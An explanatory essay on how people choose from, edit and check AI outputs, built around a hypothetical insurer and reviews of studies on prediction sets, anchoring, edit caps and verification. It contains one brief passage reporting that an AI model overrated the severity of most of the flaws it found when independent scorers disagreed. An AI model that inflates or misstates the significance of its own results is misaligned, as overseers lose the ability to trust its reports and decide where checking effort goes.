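An AI's list of options can be too long to use. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), an AI chose from 1,000 possible labels to make a list for each image, with the aim that 95% of the lists would include the correct label. Of the 25,000 test images, 13,967 had lists with at most one label, and 1,179 had lists with more than 100.

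The 96% figure is an average over all claims and does not apply to the individual claim on the handler's screen, although Hullman and colleagues found that applied researchers sometimes read it that way. If the lists covered 98% of 800 simple claims and 88% of 200 flood claims, the overall figure would still be 96%. The insurer can set separate thresholds for different kinds of claim, but it then needs enough past claims of each kind. The guarantee also fails if new claims differ from the old ones, as they might after an unusual storm.

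Conformal prediction doesn't supply missing facts either. If nobody has recorded that the customer's son was living in the house, the AI may rate refusal as almost certain, and the list may not include payment.

The method needs a fixed set of possible answers. An insurer can create one by grouping payouts into bands, but there is no fixed set of replies to a complaint. For replies, the AI has to write several drafts, and a reviewer has to count how often at least one is usable. Drafts from the same model may share a mistake, in which case showing three adds little to the chance that one is usable.

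Even with a fixed menu, the most likely options don't always make the best list for the person choosing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, which are right with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The person never confuses B with C, but she often mistakes either of them for A, and when A is right she can only guess. She is right 49% of the time with all three on the list, but 60% of the time with only B and C, because she then chooses correctly whenever either of them is the answer.

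Conformal prediction cannot produce that shorter list, since it adds options in order of probability and A comes first. De Toni and colleagues propose a method that also uses records of which answers people tend to confuse, and in simulations it gave better results than conformal prediction. An insurer might still hesitate to hide the decision its AI ranks as most likely, because in the example the person with the shorter list is always wrong when A is right.

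### Order and scores

If the AI's top-ranked option always comes first, a hurried handler can pick it every time. The insurer then gets the same 900 correct decisions the AI would make alone, and pays a handler who adds nothing. Shuffling the options prevents this, but a hurried handler who picks at random from three options gets only about 320 claims right. Ranking therefore limits the errors caused by inattention, though inattention is easier to detect when the options are shuffled. Cresswell and colleagues hid both the AI's ranking and its scores, so their results do not show whether displaying either would have helped.

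A score beside each option lets the person choosing see whether the second option has a 30% or a 3% chance of being right. Hullman and colleagues point out that a list without scores omits this information, which people need when some mistakes are more harmful than others. A doctor looking at a photograph of a patient's skin may be right to follow up a possible melanoma, a dangerous cancer, even if psoriasis is more likely. How far she should pursue it depends on how likely the melanoma is.

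Scores are useful only if they are accurate, meaning that about 30% of the options marked 30% turn out to be right. The raw scores of neural networks, the kind of AI behind most image and language systems, are often inaccurate, so the insurer should check them against past claims before showing them to anyone.

Zhang and colleagues had 600 people label images with no help, with the AI's most likely answer and its score, with ten answers and their scores, or with a conformal list. On ordinary images, people with the conformal list did no better than people who saw scored answers, and sometimes did worse. The researchers degraded other images with effects such as blur, snow and frost, which made the AI's scores less reliable. On those images, the conformal list had some advantage, especially when it was short. The displays differed in length as well as in how they showed uncertainty, so the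 experiment does not isolate the effect of scores.

### Whether the person may leave the list

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found that letting people reject the AI's whole list of options made them less accurate, even though the right answer was sometimes missing from the list. They collected 194,407 predictions from 2,751 people online, who had to say which of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or oven, a distorted image belonged to. Unaided, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI was right 84.8%.

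The researchers then gave people conformal lists built with many thresholds. In the strict version, people had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and choose any category. People were more accurate with the strict version across the range of thresholds that gave competitive results.

Leaving the list helps when the right answer is missing and the person finds it elsewhere, but hurts when she gives up a right answer that was there. In the lenient version, which let people leave the list, there were fewer cases where they succeeded without the right answer on it than cases where they failed with it there. That comparison overstates the harm from leaving, because some of the failures were wrong choices from the list, which the strict version also allows. Still, the strict version gave better results overall, so people must have lost more by leaving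 than they gained.

The result would reverse if people left the list at the right moments. Let c be the coverage, r the share of lists without the right answer on which the person finds it anyway, and w the share of lists with the right answer on which she would have chosen correctly but leaves and gets it wrong. Freedom to leave pays if

(1 − c) × r > c × w.

At the insurer, the list lacks the right decision for 40 claims. Suppose a handler who remembers phone calls can go outside the list and decides 20 of them correctly. She makes more correct decisions overall if she abandons fewer than 20 correct choices on the other 960 claims, or about 2%. Letting people choose outside the list therefore helps more when coverage is low or when they have private information. The participants in the image study were not specialists and saw the same pictures as the AI, so they probably had little to add.

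Requiring people to choose from the list also causes some people who would have been right unaided to get the case wrong, because the list omits the correct answer. Average accuracy hides these errors. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. In their experiments, every setting that restricted people's choices caused some counterfactual harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy did not keep it below 1%.

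An organisation can estimate this harm before it introduces a list by counting the past cases in which a person decided correctly unaided and the AI's list would have left out their answer. If that happens in 8 of 500 old claims, the estimated harm is 1.6%, and longer lists would reduce it. The estimate assumes that shortening a list never makes someone miss a right answer that is still on it.

The insurer could also add a "none of these" button that sends the claim to a second handler. The first handler could then report a missing option without substituting her own decision, and the insurer could record how often she was right to press the button.

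### When choosing beats the AI's first choice

The insurer could use the AI's first choice without involving anyone, so a list is worth showing only if the handler does better than that. Let a be the probability that the AI's first choice is right, c the coverage, and p the probability that the person picks the right answer from a list that contains it. If she has to stay on the list, she is right with probability c × p. Choosing improves on the AI's first choice only if

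c × p > a, which means p > a / c.

For the insurer, a is 0.90 and c is 0.96, so the break-even is 93.75%. If a handler picks correctly from 92% of the lists that contain the right decision, she decides 1,000 × 0.96 × 0.92 = 883 claims correctly, compared with 900 for the AI alone. At 95% she would decide 912 correctly, and at 100% she would decide 960 correctly.

Lists with only one option make p overstate how good the handler's judgement is. Suppose that 600 of the 960 lists with the right decision contain nothing else. She gets all 600 right by clicking the only option. To reach 900, she needs to get 300 of the other 360 right, or 83%, which is also how often the AI's first choice is right on those lists. The insurer should therefore judge her on the longer lists, where she has a choice to make.

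The three tasks in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues show how hard the rule can be to satisfy. The rule applies only approximately to that trial, because people could choose options that weren't on the list.

| Task | AI's first choice right (a) | Coverage (c) | Break-even (a / c) | Did people with the list beat the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 88.5% | Yes |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 73.2% | No |
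| Names in sentences | 91.1% | 98.2% | 92.8% | No |

In the emotion task, people with the list were right 59.1% of the time. They therefore picked correctly from at most 64% of the lists that contained the right answer, well below the break-even rate. The lists still made them more accurate than people without help, so a company that only compared its staff with and without the list might not notice that the AI's first choice was more accurate than both. In the object task, people were more accurate than the AI even without help.

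The break-even usually rises as the AI improves, because its first choice is wrong less often. If a new model's first choice were right 95% of the time (a = 0.95) and its list contained the right decision 97% of the time (c = 0.97), the handler would have to choose correctly from 97.9% of the lists that contain the right decision to break even. Showing a list may therefore reduce accuracy after an upgrade, even if it helped with the old model.

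### The pull of the middle option

People's choices also depend on the other options shown. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. The posters ranged from sparse to busy. In sets that covered the whole range, people chose one of the two posters at its centre 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In sets of similar posters, the figure was 34%. The researchers shuffled the positions, so a preference for the middle of the screen does not explain the result. People gave similar reasons for choosing central posters and other posters, which suggests that they did not notice the bias.

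The contrast between 56% and 34% is less clear than it looks. The sets of similar posters had four designs at or very near the centre, but Chen and Jiao counted choices of only two, and the other two may have taken some of the votes. They also made the posters by hand to control how varied they were, so people's choices among AI-generated designs may differ. Chen and Jiao acknowledge that people may have been avoiding extremes, as shoppers often do by picking the mid-priced product.

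If handlers treat payouts the same way, they will tend to choose €1,900 from a list of €1,500, €1,900 and €2,400, even when the file supports a different amount. Replacing the €1,500 with €3,000 would make €2,400 the middle option. The insurer can test for this by adding an unusually high or low payout to some lists for old claims and checking whether the handlers' choices change.

### Accepting suggestions one by one

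When the AI offers several suggestions, such as edits to a letter, the user can accept them all without thinking about any of them. Many writing tools make this easy by offering to apply a whole batch of edits at once. The obvious remedy is to require a separate decision on each edit. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested that remedy and a more demanding one with students in a university data science course.

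Students wrote short proposals for a data analysis, and a language model, GPT-4.1, made eight suggestions for improving each proposal. The researchers had it make four of the eight flawed. For example, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a second also had to write a reason for every decision. Together, these two groups had 129 students. A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once.

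Deciding on each suggestion separately did not make students noticeably less likely to accept them all. In the group that did this without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, about the same as the 32% of the third group who accepted the whole batch. Students who accepted all eight one by one took a median of 53 seconds, compared with 121 seconds for the rest of their group.

Written reasons cut students' acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%, while acceptance of sound ones went from 81% to 86%, a difference that could be chance. Students had therefore become better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, and were not just rejecting more overall. About 16% still accepted every suggestion.

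Many of the reasons were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "it's reasonable", and some repeated the AI's claim that a change would improve the flow. Of those who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that the theory might be false. More objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. A student who rejects an invented theory only because it contradicts her argument might well accept one that supports it.

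It isn't clear why the requirement worked. Students who had to give reasons spent much longer on their decisions, and they may have taken the request as a hint that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues could not separate these effects from the effect of reasoning. They also did not measure whether the revised proposals were better.

Half the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the 65% and 41% are not estimates for everyday work. Suppose 5 in 100 suggestions were flawed and written reasons again reduced acceptance of flawed ones by 24 percentage points. Staff would have to write 100 reasons to reject about one more flawed suggestion. The insurer might ask for written reasons when a suggestion changes the grounds for refusing a claim, but probably not when it only changes punctuation.

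## Editing what the AI has produced

Someone who can edit an AI's suggestion can keep a good idea and delete an incorrect reference, while someone who can only accept or reject the suggestion may have to give up the idea because of that reference. Editing also lets people reach answers the AI didn't propose, though they can introduce new mistakes in the process.

Handlers at the insurer edit in three ways. They adjust numbers, such as lowering a proposed payout from €2,400 to €1,900; revise text, such as part of a letter to a customer; and override decisions, such as replacing a refusal with a payment. An adjusted number can be closer to the right one without being exact, so the size of the change matters as well as its direction. Overriding a refusal is either right or wrong. A letter contains many separate statements, so a handler can improve its tone but leave a wrong date in it.

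### How far to move a number

Suppose the AI estimates a repair at €10,000 and the right figure is €10,400. Let e be the AI's error, here €400, and d the size of the handler's edit. If she edits in the right direction, the remaining error is the difference between e and d. The edit improves the estimate only if d is less than 2e, here €800. An edit in the wrong direction always increases the error by d.

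| Edit | New figure | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | €400 |
| Add €200 | €10,200 | €200 |
| Add €600 | €10,600 | €200 |
| Add €800 | €10,800 | €400 |
| Add €1,000 | €11,000 | €600 |
| Subtract €100 | €9,900 | €500 |

The handler doesn't know e when she edits, or she would just enter the right figure. She may not be sure of the direction either. Let q be the probability that she gets the direction right. Edits no larger than the AI's error reduce the average error if q is above one half. Larger edits do so only if

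d < 2qe.

With q at 75% and e at €400, the limit is €600. A handler who always moves the figure by €600 ends up €200 closer to the right amount three times out of four and €600 further away the fourth time, so she breaks even on average. If the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, the limit falls to 2e(2q − 1), which here is €400.

The more accurate the AI, the less an edit can improve its estimate. If a new model is off by only €200 on such claims, a handler who still changes estimates by €600 will make every one worse, even if she always changes them in the right direction. The insurer should therefore check after an upgrade whether its handlers' edits still help.

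### Which edits improved sales forecasts

For decades, companies have let people edit computer forecasts. Typically, software predicts next month's sales from past sales, and planners change the figure if they know about something the software doesn't account for, such as a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, compared more than 12,000 edited forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer with actual sales. The manufacturers' results show how often planners made each kind of edit and how it changed the percentage error.

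| Edit | Share of upward edits | Median change in error | Share of downward edits | Median change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, too small | 34% | −15 points | 47% | −21 points |
| Right direction, too large | 32% | −1 point | 25% | −3 points |
| Wrong direction | 34% | +22 points | 28% | +11 points |

The middle row fits the 2e rule. Some edits in that row overshot by less than the original error and so reduced the error, while others overshot by more and increased it, so the median effect was close to zero.

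Downward edits reduced the manufacturers' average error from 46.9% to 26.6%, whereas upward edits raised it from 29.1% to 39.6%. The median error fell slightly even for upward edits, so a minority of very bad edits caused most of the increase in the average. At the retailer, half of the upward edits went in the wrong direction, and the average error rose from 32.1% to 64.9%. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), the published version of the study, also reports that upward edits helped less often and were more often in the wrong direction.

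Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this to optimism about sales. The retailer's staff also seem to have confused the forecast with the amount they wanted in stock. Claims handlers might be biased in either direction, for example towards higher payouts if they feel sorry for customers, or towards lower ones if managers praise them for keeping payouts low. The insurer should therefore examine increases and decreases separately.

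Planners got the direction wrong more often with small edits than with large ones, although the 2e rule might suggest that small edits are safe. Among the manufacturers' upward edits, 55% of the smaller half went in the right direction, compared with 74% of the larger half. The researchers attribute this to planners hedging when their information is weak. Even so, blocking the smaller half of the edits did not reliably improve accuracy.

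Another remedy is to halve every edit. This reduces the harm from edits in the wrong direction and improves edits in the right direction if they are more than a third larger than needed. When Fildes and colleagues tried it on data they had held back, it reduced the manufacturers' average error on upward edits from 42.5% to 38.1%, but the unedited forecasts had an error of only 32.3%. On downward edits, which were often too small already, halving raised the error from 29.8% to 49.3%. A formula that weighted the planners' edits by their past record worked better overall.

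The software in this study was simple, and planners may have made some of their edits to compensate for its faults. At the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's gave better forecasts than either the software or the planners. A good AI's output would need less correction. The planners also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. At three of the four companies, the software had a field for notes, but planners filled it in so erratically that they could not use it to explain their past edits. None of the companies reviewed why edits had gone in the wrong direction.

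### The pull of the AI's number

People may also edit too little because the AI's number anchors them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round they did half the images under time pressure. The AI was a working system that did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

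One way to measure the AI's influence is the weight of advice:

w = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate).

If a pathologist estimates 20% unaided, the AI estimates 40% and she settles on 30%, then the weight she gave the AI's estimate, w, is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own, and that its influence grew under time pressure.

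Moving an estimate halfway towards a wrong figure can change a patient's treatment. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the pathologist's original estimate of 20% was right, the sample isn't good enough, but her revised estimate of 30% is above the minimum. The laboratory may then run the test and get a falsely reassuring result.

The AI improved the pathologists' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, a pathologist whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. The AI may not have caused all of these reversals, because experts' estimates of tumour cells are inconsistent and no group repeated the task without help. The AI's large influence also doesn't prove bias, because a person should give roughly half the weight to independent advice that is about as good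 as her own judgement.

Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. So a handler may feel sure of an edited payout because it is close to the AI's figure.

### Why organisations let people edit

People may refuse to use an AI if they can't edit what it produces. This is the main argument against an insurer banning edits, even if edits often go wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict the rankings of 20 American school students on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could use a statistical model and knew that it was off by 17.5 points on average. They earned more for accurate predictions.

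When people had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or rely entirely on their own, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% in a group that could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, and 73% in a group that could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount. Both groups that could change the model's predictions made more accurate predictions than the group that couldn't.

The gain came from getting people to use the model, and their edits did not have to improve its predictions. People who could adjust the predictions by up to 10 points changed them by only 4.7 points on average. People in the group that could not edit made their own predictions without seeing the model's, and their predictions differed from the model's by 18.7 points.

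In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were about as willing to use the model when they could change it only slightly as when they could change it a lot. People whose adjustments were limited also did better over time than people who could adjust without limit. Giving staff a little control may therefore be enough for an organisation that wants them to accept an AI.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same prediction task with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, and had less encouraging results. Participants chose between recommendations from a model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit their chosen recommendation unchanged, while others could edit it freely. Those who could not edit chose the model 66% of the time. The option to edit raised that by 7 percentage points,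 but the edits made the predictions less accurate.

The edits were also poorly targeted. People were less likely to change a recommendation when its error was large, and they tended to change it less when they did. Under the 2e rule, this pattern hurts accuracy, because a 10-point edit in the right direction removes a third of a 30-point error but turns a 3-point error into a 7-point one. Participants had only the student profile that the model had used, and nobody told them during the experiment how accurate their predictions were, so they had little basis for knowing which recommendations to correct.

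The two experiments differ in what people would have done if they had not been allowed to edit. In the first, most would have ignored the model and made worse predictions, so allowing edits helped even if the edits were poor. In the second, everyone had to use a recommendation, so allowing edits could help only if the edits were good. If the insurer's handlers are free to disregard the AI and set payouts themselves, letting them adjust its figures may bring payouts closer to its recommendations. If the AI's payouts already go out by default, allowing edits won't increase use of the AI, and the insurer should allow them only where handlers know or notice something that improves the figure.

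People may want the right to edit for other reasons. Participants who could edit rated their confidence in the predictions they submitted at 48 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 for those who could not. But their edits reduced accuracy, so the insurer can't use handlers' satisfaction with an editing tool as evidence that the tool works.

### Limiting overrides

Overriding a yes-or-no decision reverses it, so an override helps only if the AI was wrong. The insurer's AI gets 90% of claims right. A handler who overrides 50 of its proposals at random will spoil about 45 correct decisions and fix at most 5. To break even, she has to find claims on which the AI is wrong about half the time. If she knows a decisive fact that the AI lacks, she has good reason to think she has found such a claim.

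A cap on overrides may encourage people to choose them more carefully. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a cap with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An algorithm set how much of each product to restock. Under randomly assigned policies, some workers could not override the algorithm, some could do so freely, and some could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

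| Policy | Inventory, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No loss |

Workers with the cap achieved about two thirds of the inventory reduction without losing sales. They did so by making better choices about which products to override. The benefits were largest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong financial incentives, and for products whose sales were growing.

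This is better evidence for workplaces than the prediction experiments, because it measured a real business's sales while participants did their normal jobs. However, it tested only one cap, and only on reductions. Leaving reductions uncapped might suit sales forecasts, where downward edits were the ones that usually helped, but it may not suit restocking, because a worker who leaves too little stock in a machine loses sales when it runs out.

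A company can limit the size or number of edits. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could change half the predictions by any amount made larger changes to those predictions than people who could change all of them by up to 10 points. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the researchers suspected that limiting the size would work better. A size limit reduces the damage a bad edit can do. When the number is limited, people have to decide which edits matter most.

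Limits on the size or number of changes can block a necessary correction. If a claims handler may change payouts by at most 10%, she can't correct a repair estimate in which the AI has left out a whole room. If she has used up her overrides for the day, she has to let through a refusal she knows is wrong. A vending company can accept an occasional bad quantity because it loses only a few sales. An insurer would need an exception, such as passing the claim to a colleague when the right correction exceeds the limit.

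### Errors that stay in edited texts

Editing a text makes it look checked, which a study of doctors suggests can be misleading. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

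On average, the doctors failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem in each faulty draft, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. The study used only four faulty drafts, so it can't give a reliable error rate for practice, but it shows that trained people can leave serious mistakes in texts they edit in their own field.

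People can correct a text much better when they have something to compare it with. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer can check a dictated note against what the speaker said, but a doctor editing a reply to a patient has to work out what it should contain from the patient's records and her own knowledge. The review also found that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

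According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests, where a small mistake can alter the meaning. They also turn paragraphs into lists, move information to other sections and cut repetition. An insurer that only counts the words its handlers change can't tell whether they are catching errors or improving the style.

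Many edits may not affect the quality of the outcome. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which an AI system called g-AMIE drafted notes and messages to patients, and primary care doctors reviewed them. The doctors often edited the notes, particularly the treatment plans, and much of their editing shortened the text. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. Shorter notes may still save the next reader time.

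Adapting a general answer to local circumstances is more clearly useful. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The AI's drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to how the hospital worked and what its patients expected. If handlers at the insurer keep adding the same phone number or explanation of a form, putting it in the AI's standing instructions would be more efficient.

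The doctors in that study either changed the text themselves or told the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. An instruction such as "make this more sympathetic" lets the AI rewrite sentences that the handler has already read. A letter that correctly said the insurer was still considering a claim might now imply that the insurer will pay. The tool should highlight every change after each instruction so the handler knows what to read again.

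Doctors may also spend more time editing an AI's reply than they would need to write one, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes judging drafts by how much editing they would need, based on how closely they match the replies that clinicians wrote.

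*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In hospital trials, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Many clinicians felt their workload had gone down, but the studies did not consistently find that drafts saved time, so doctors may not notice the time they lose to editing. The insurer should time its handlers with and without drafts, separately for routine and complicated letters, because a poor draft takes longest to fix in a complicated letter.

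### When the draft is better than the editor

As AI drafts improve, people may start to make them worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or evaluating contracts with suppliers. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Experts in the same field graded the results out of 7, and participants received double pay for a task if they scored 5 or more.

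For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the experts grade answers that the models produced on their own. Their grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, however good their model was.

| Who did the work | With the weaker models | With the strongest models |
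|---|---|---|
| AI alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 | About 5 to 6 |
| Person with AI | About 4.3 | About 4.3 |

People therefore improved the weaker models' work, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the model produced alone. Merali suggests that people can improve a text only if it is slightly better than what they could write themselves, and that they bring a much better text down towards their own level. If so, an insurer that upgrades its AI may see no improvement in its letters as long as handlers rewrite them.

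The evidence for a ceiling at 4.3 is weaker than it looks. Average grades vary widely between models, and removing either of two outliers, one very high and one very low, might change the trend. The analysis partly addresses this by giving more weight to models that more people used and adjusting for task difficulty. It found no sign that assisted work improved with better models (p ≈ 0.85), but it could have missed a moderate improvement because the data are so noisy.

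The experiment was also not designed to find out why assisted work stayed at the same level. Bad editing is one possible reason, but people may also have stopped as soon as the result seemed good enough. They earned the same basic pay however long they took, and those with newer models finished sooner, by about 8% for each year of progress. They may also never have seen the model's best answer. The models working alone received the whole task, while a person in a chat window may ask for only part of it or leave out a requirement. Similar losses occurred in the medical trial in which people described symptoms to a chatbot.

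The ceiling may not apply to all kinds of work either. In Merali (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, again using one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in computing power raised the grades of the assisted translations by 0.18 standard deviations and made the translators 12.3% faster. Translators always have the original text to check a draft against, which might make it easier to recognise what is already right and leave it alone, but neither trial tested this.

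The insurer would need to know the reason before deciding what to change. If its handlers spoil good drafts by rewriting them, it could ask them to correct only factual errors. If the letters are poor because handlers give the AI incomplete instructions, restricting edits would make the letters worse, and the insurer should instead have the AI draft each letter from the full claim file. To find out which is happening, it can save the AI's first draft of each letter and the version sent, and have someone who doesn't know which is which grade both. If the first drafts get better grades, the editing is making the letters worse. If both get poor grades, the insurer can have the AI write the same letters again from the full file and see whether they improve.

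## Checking whether an output is correct

Because rewriting can make a good letter worse, the insurer might ask its handlers only to decide whether each letter may go out, without changing it. In this role, called verifying, the handler doesn't have to produce anything, but she has to stop the wrong outputs and leave the correct ones alone. If the AI is accurate, needless rejections can do more damage than missed errors.

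### What a checker needs

A checker needs a standard of correctness, evidence that doesn't come from the AI, enough time, and the power to stop the output.

To check a refusal, a handler could ask whether the clause that the AI cites exists, whether it was in force on the day of the damage, and whether the facts in the file meet its conditions. These questions give her a standard, which "Does this refusal look right?" does not. A test that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran on its own AI suggests that a stated rule can make a large difference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule that the program should have followed. When the model had to infer the rules from the code, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code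 and 8 by trying to argue that the code was correct. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found 20 and 21 respectively. A general checklist would probably help a handler less, because the checker in this test was an AI and each rule was the one that the bug broke, which also told the model where to look.

A handler who reads only the AI's summary of a file can't see what the summary got wrong, so she needs evidence of her own. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives an example from software security. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated the severity of 27 flaws it had found. Independent scorers and the people who maintain the software disagreed with 14 of the ratings, and 13 of those were too high. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it low because an attacker would already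 need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. The maintainers knew how people set up and run the program, which is hard to tell from source code.

The same project had too few people to check its results. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, but by May 2026 outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%). Those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the accuracy of the other 21,119 is unknown. The insurer should work out how long checking takes before it promises that a person checks everything. One handler working 35 hours a week has about two minutes per claim if 1,000 arrive each week, which may be enough to read a refusal letter but not the file behind it.

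The handler must also be able to hold the letter. If she can only add a comment and it goes out at five o'clock anyway, her verdict has no effect. Even formal authority to hold it may not be enough if her manager makes her justify every claim she holds but never asks about the ones she releases.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of a maze. Finding out whether there is a way through can take a long search, but if an AI draws a path, a person only has to follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. A valid path proves that there is a way through, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

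A small change to the question can make checking difficult again. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI names the one with the shortest route. A drawing of that route doesn't show that the routes to the other two are longer. Fok and Weld expect that drawings would help only if people saw the shortest route to every exit.

The insurer's AI produces outputs of both kinds.

| AI's output | What a quick check can settle | What takes much longer |
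|---|---|---|
| "Clause 14 excludes this damage" | Whether clause 14 contains that exclusion | Whether another clause restores the cover |
| "The repairs cost €2,400" | Whether the items on the invoice add up | Whether the plumber charged a fair price |
| "Nothing in the policy excludes this damage" | Almost nothing | Reading the whole policy |
| "The customer is probably lying" | Almost nothing | Investigating the claim |

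The insurer can sometimes make checking easier by asking the AI to list every exclusion in the policy next to the fact that shows it doesn't apply, instead of only stating that nothing excludes the damage. The handler can then check each exclusion against its fact, and ordinary software can confirm that no exclusion is missing from the list.

Easy checking can make even a poor AI useful. In another example from Fok and Weld, Avery labels 80% of images correctly when working alone. The AI labels only 10% correctly, but Avery can always tell when it is right. Avery accepts those answers and labels the other images unaided, which gives an accuracy of 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%.

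If a claims handler checks an AI's fraud judgment by assessing the claim again herself, her verdict is only a second opinion. Suppose the AI is right about fraud in 90% of claims and she is right in 85%. When they disagree, she is wrong more often than the AI, so she needs a specific reason to overrule it, such as knowing about a phone call that isn't recorded in the file.

### What checking gains and loses

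An organisation can use three numbers to estimate whether a checker improves its decisions. The error rate, e, is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, s, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker stops. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the checker stops or spoils.

A share e of all outputs is wrong, and she catches a share s of those, so she removes errors in e·s of all cases. The remaining 1 − e are correct, and she rejects a share f of those, so she adds errors in (1 − e)·f of all cases. If every error she catches ends up right and every correct output she rejects ends up wrong, the net gain per case is

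e·s − (1 − e)·f.

If an AI proposes decisions on 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, a handler who finds the 60 errors that the insurer's files reveal has a catch rate of 60%. If she also rejects 5% of the 900 correct proposals, she adds 45 errors, so her net gain is 15 claims. The table shows how the same handler's results change as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Errors removed per 1,000 claims | Errors added | Net gain |
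|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 7.7% | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | −43.5 |

Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even error rate:

e = f / (s + f).

If a claims handler catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct proposals, she makes the insurer's decisions worse on average when the AI errs on fewer than 7.7% of claims. At an error rate of 1%, training her to catch more errors would not help much. In 1,000 claims, she could catch all 10 errors but would wrongly reject an average of 49.5 of the 990 correct proposals, leaving the insurer with 39.5 more wrong decisions than if it had accepted every proposal. To break even with a catch rate of 60%, she would have to reject no more than 6 of the 990.

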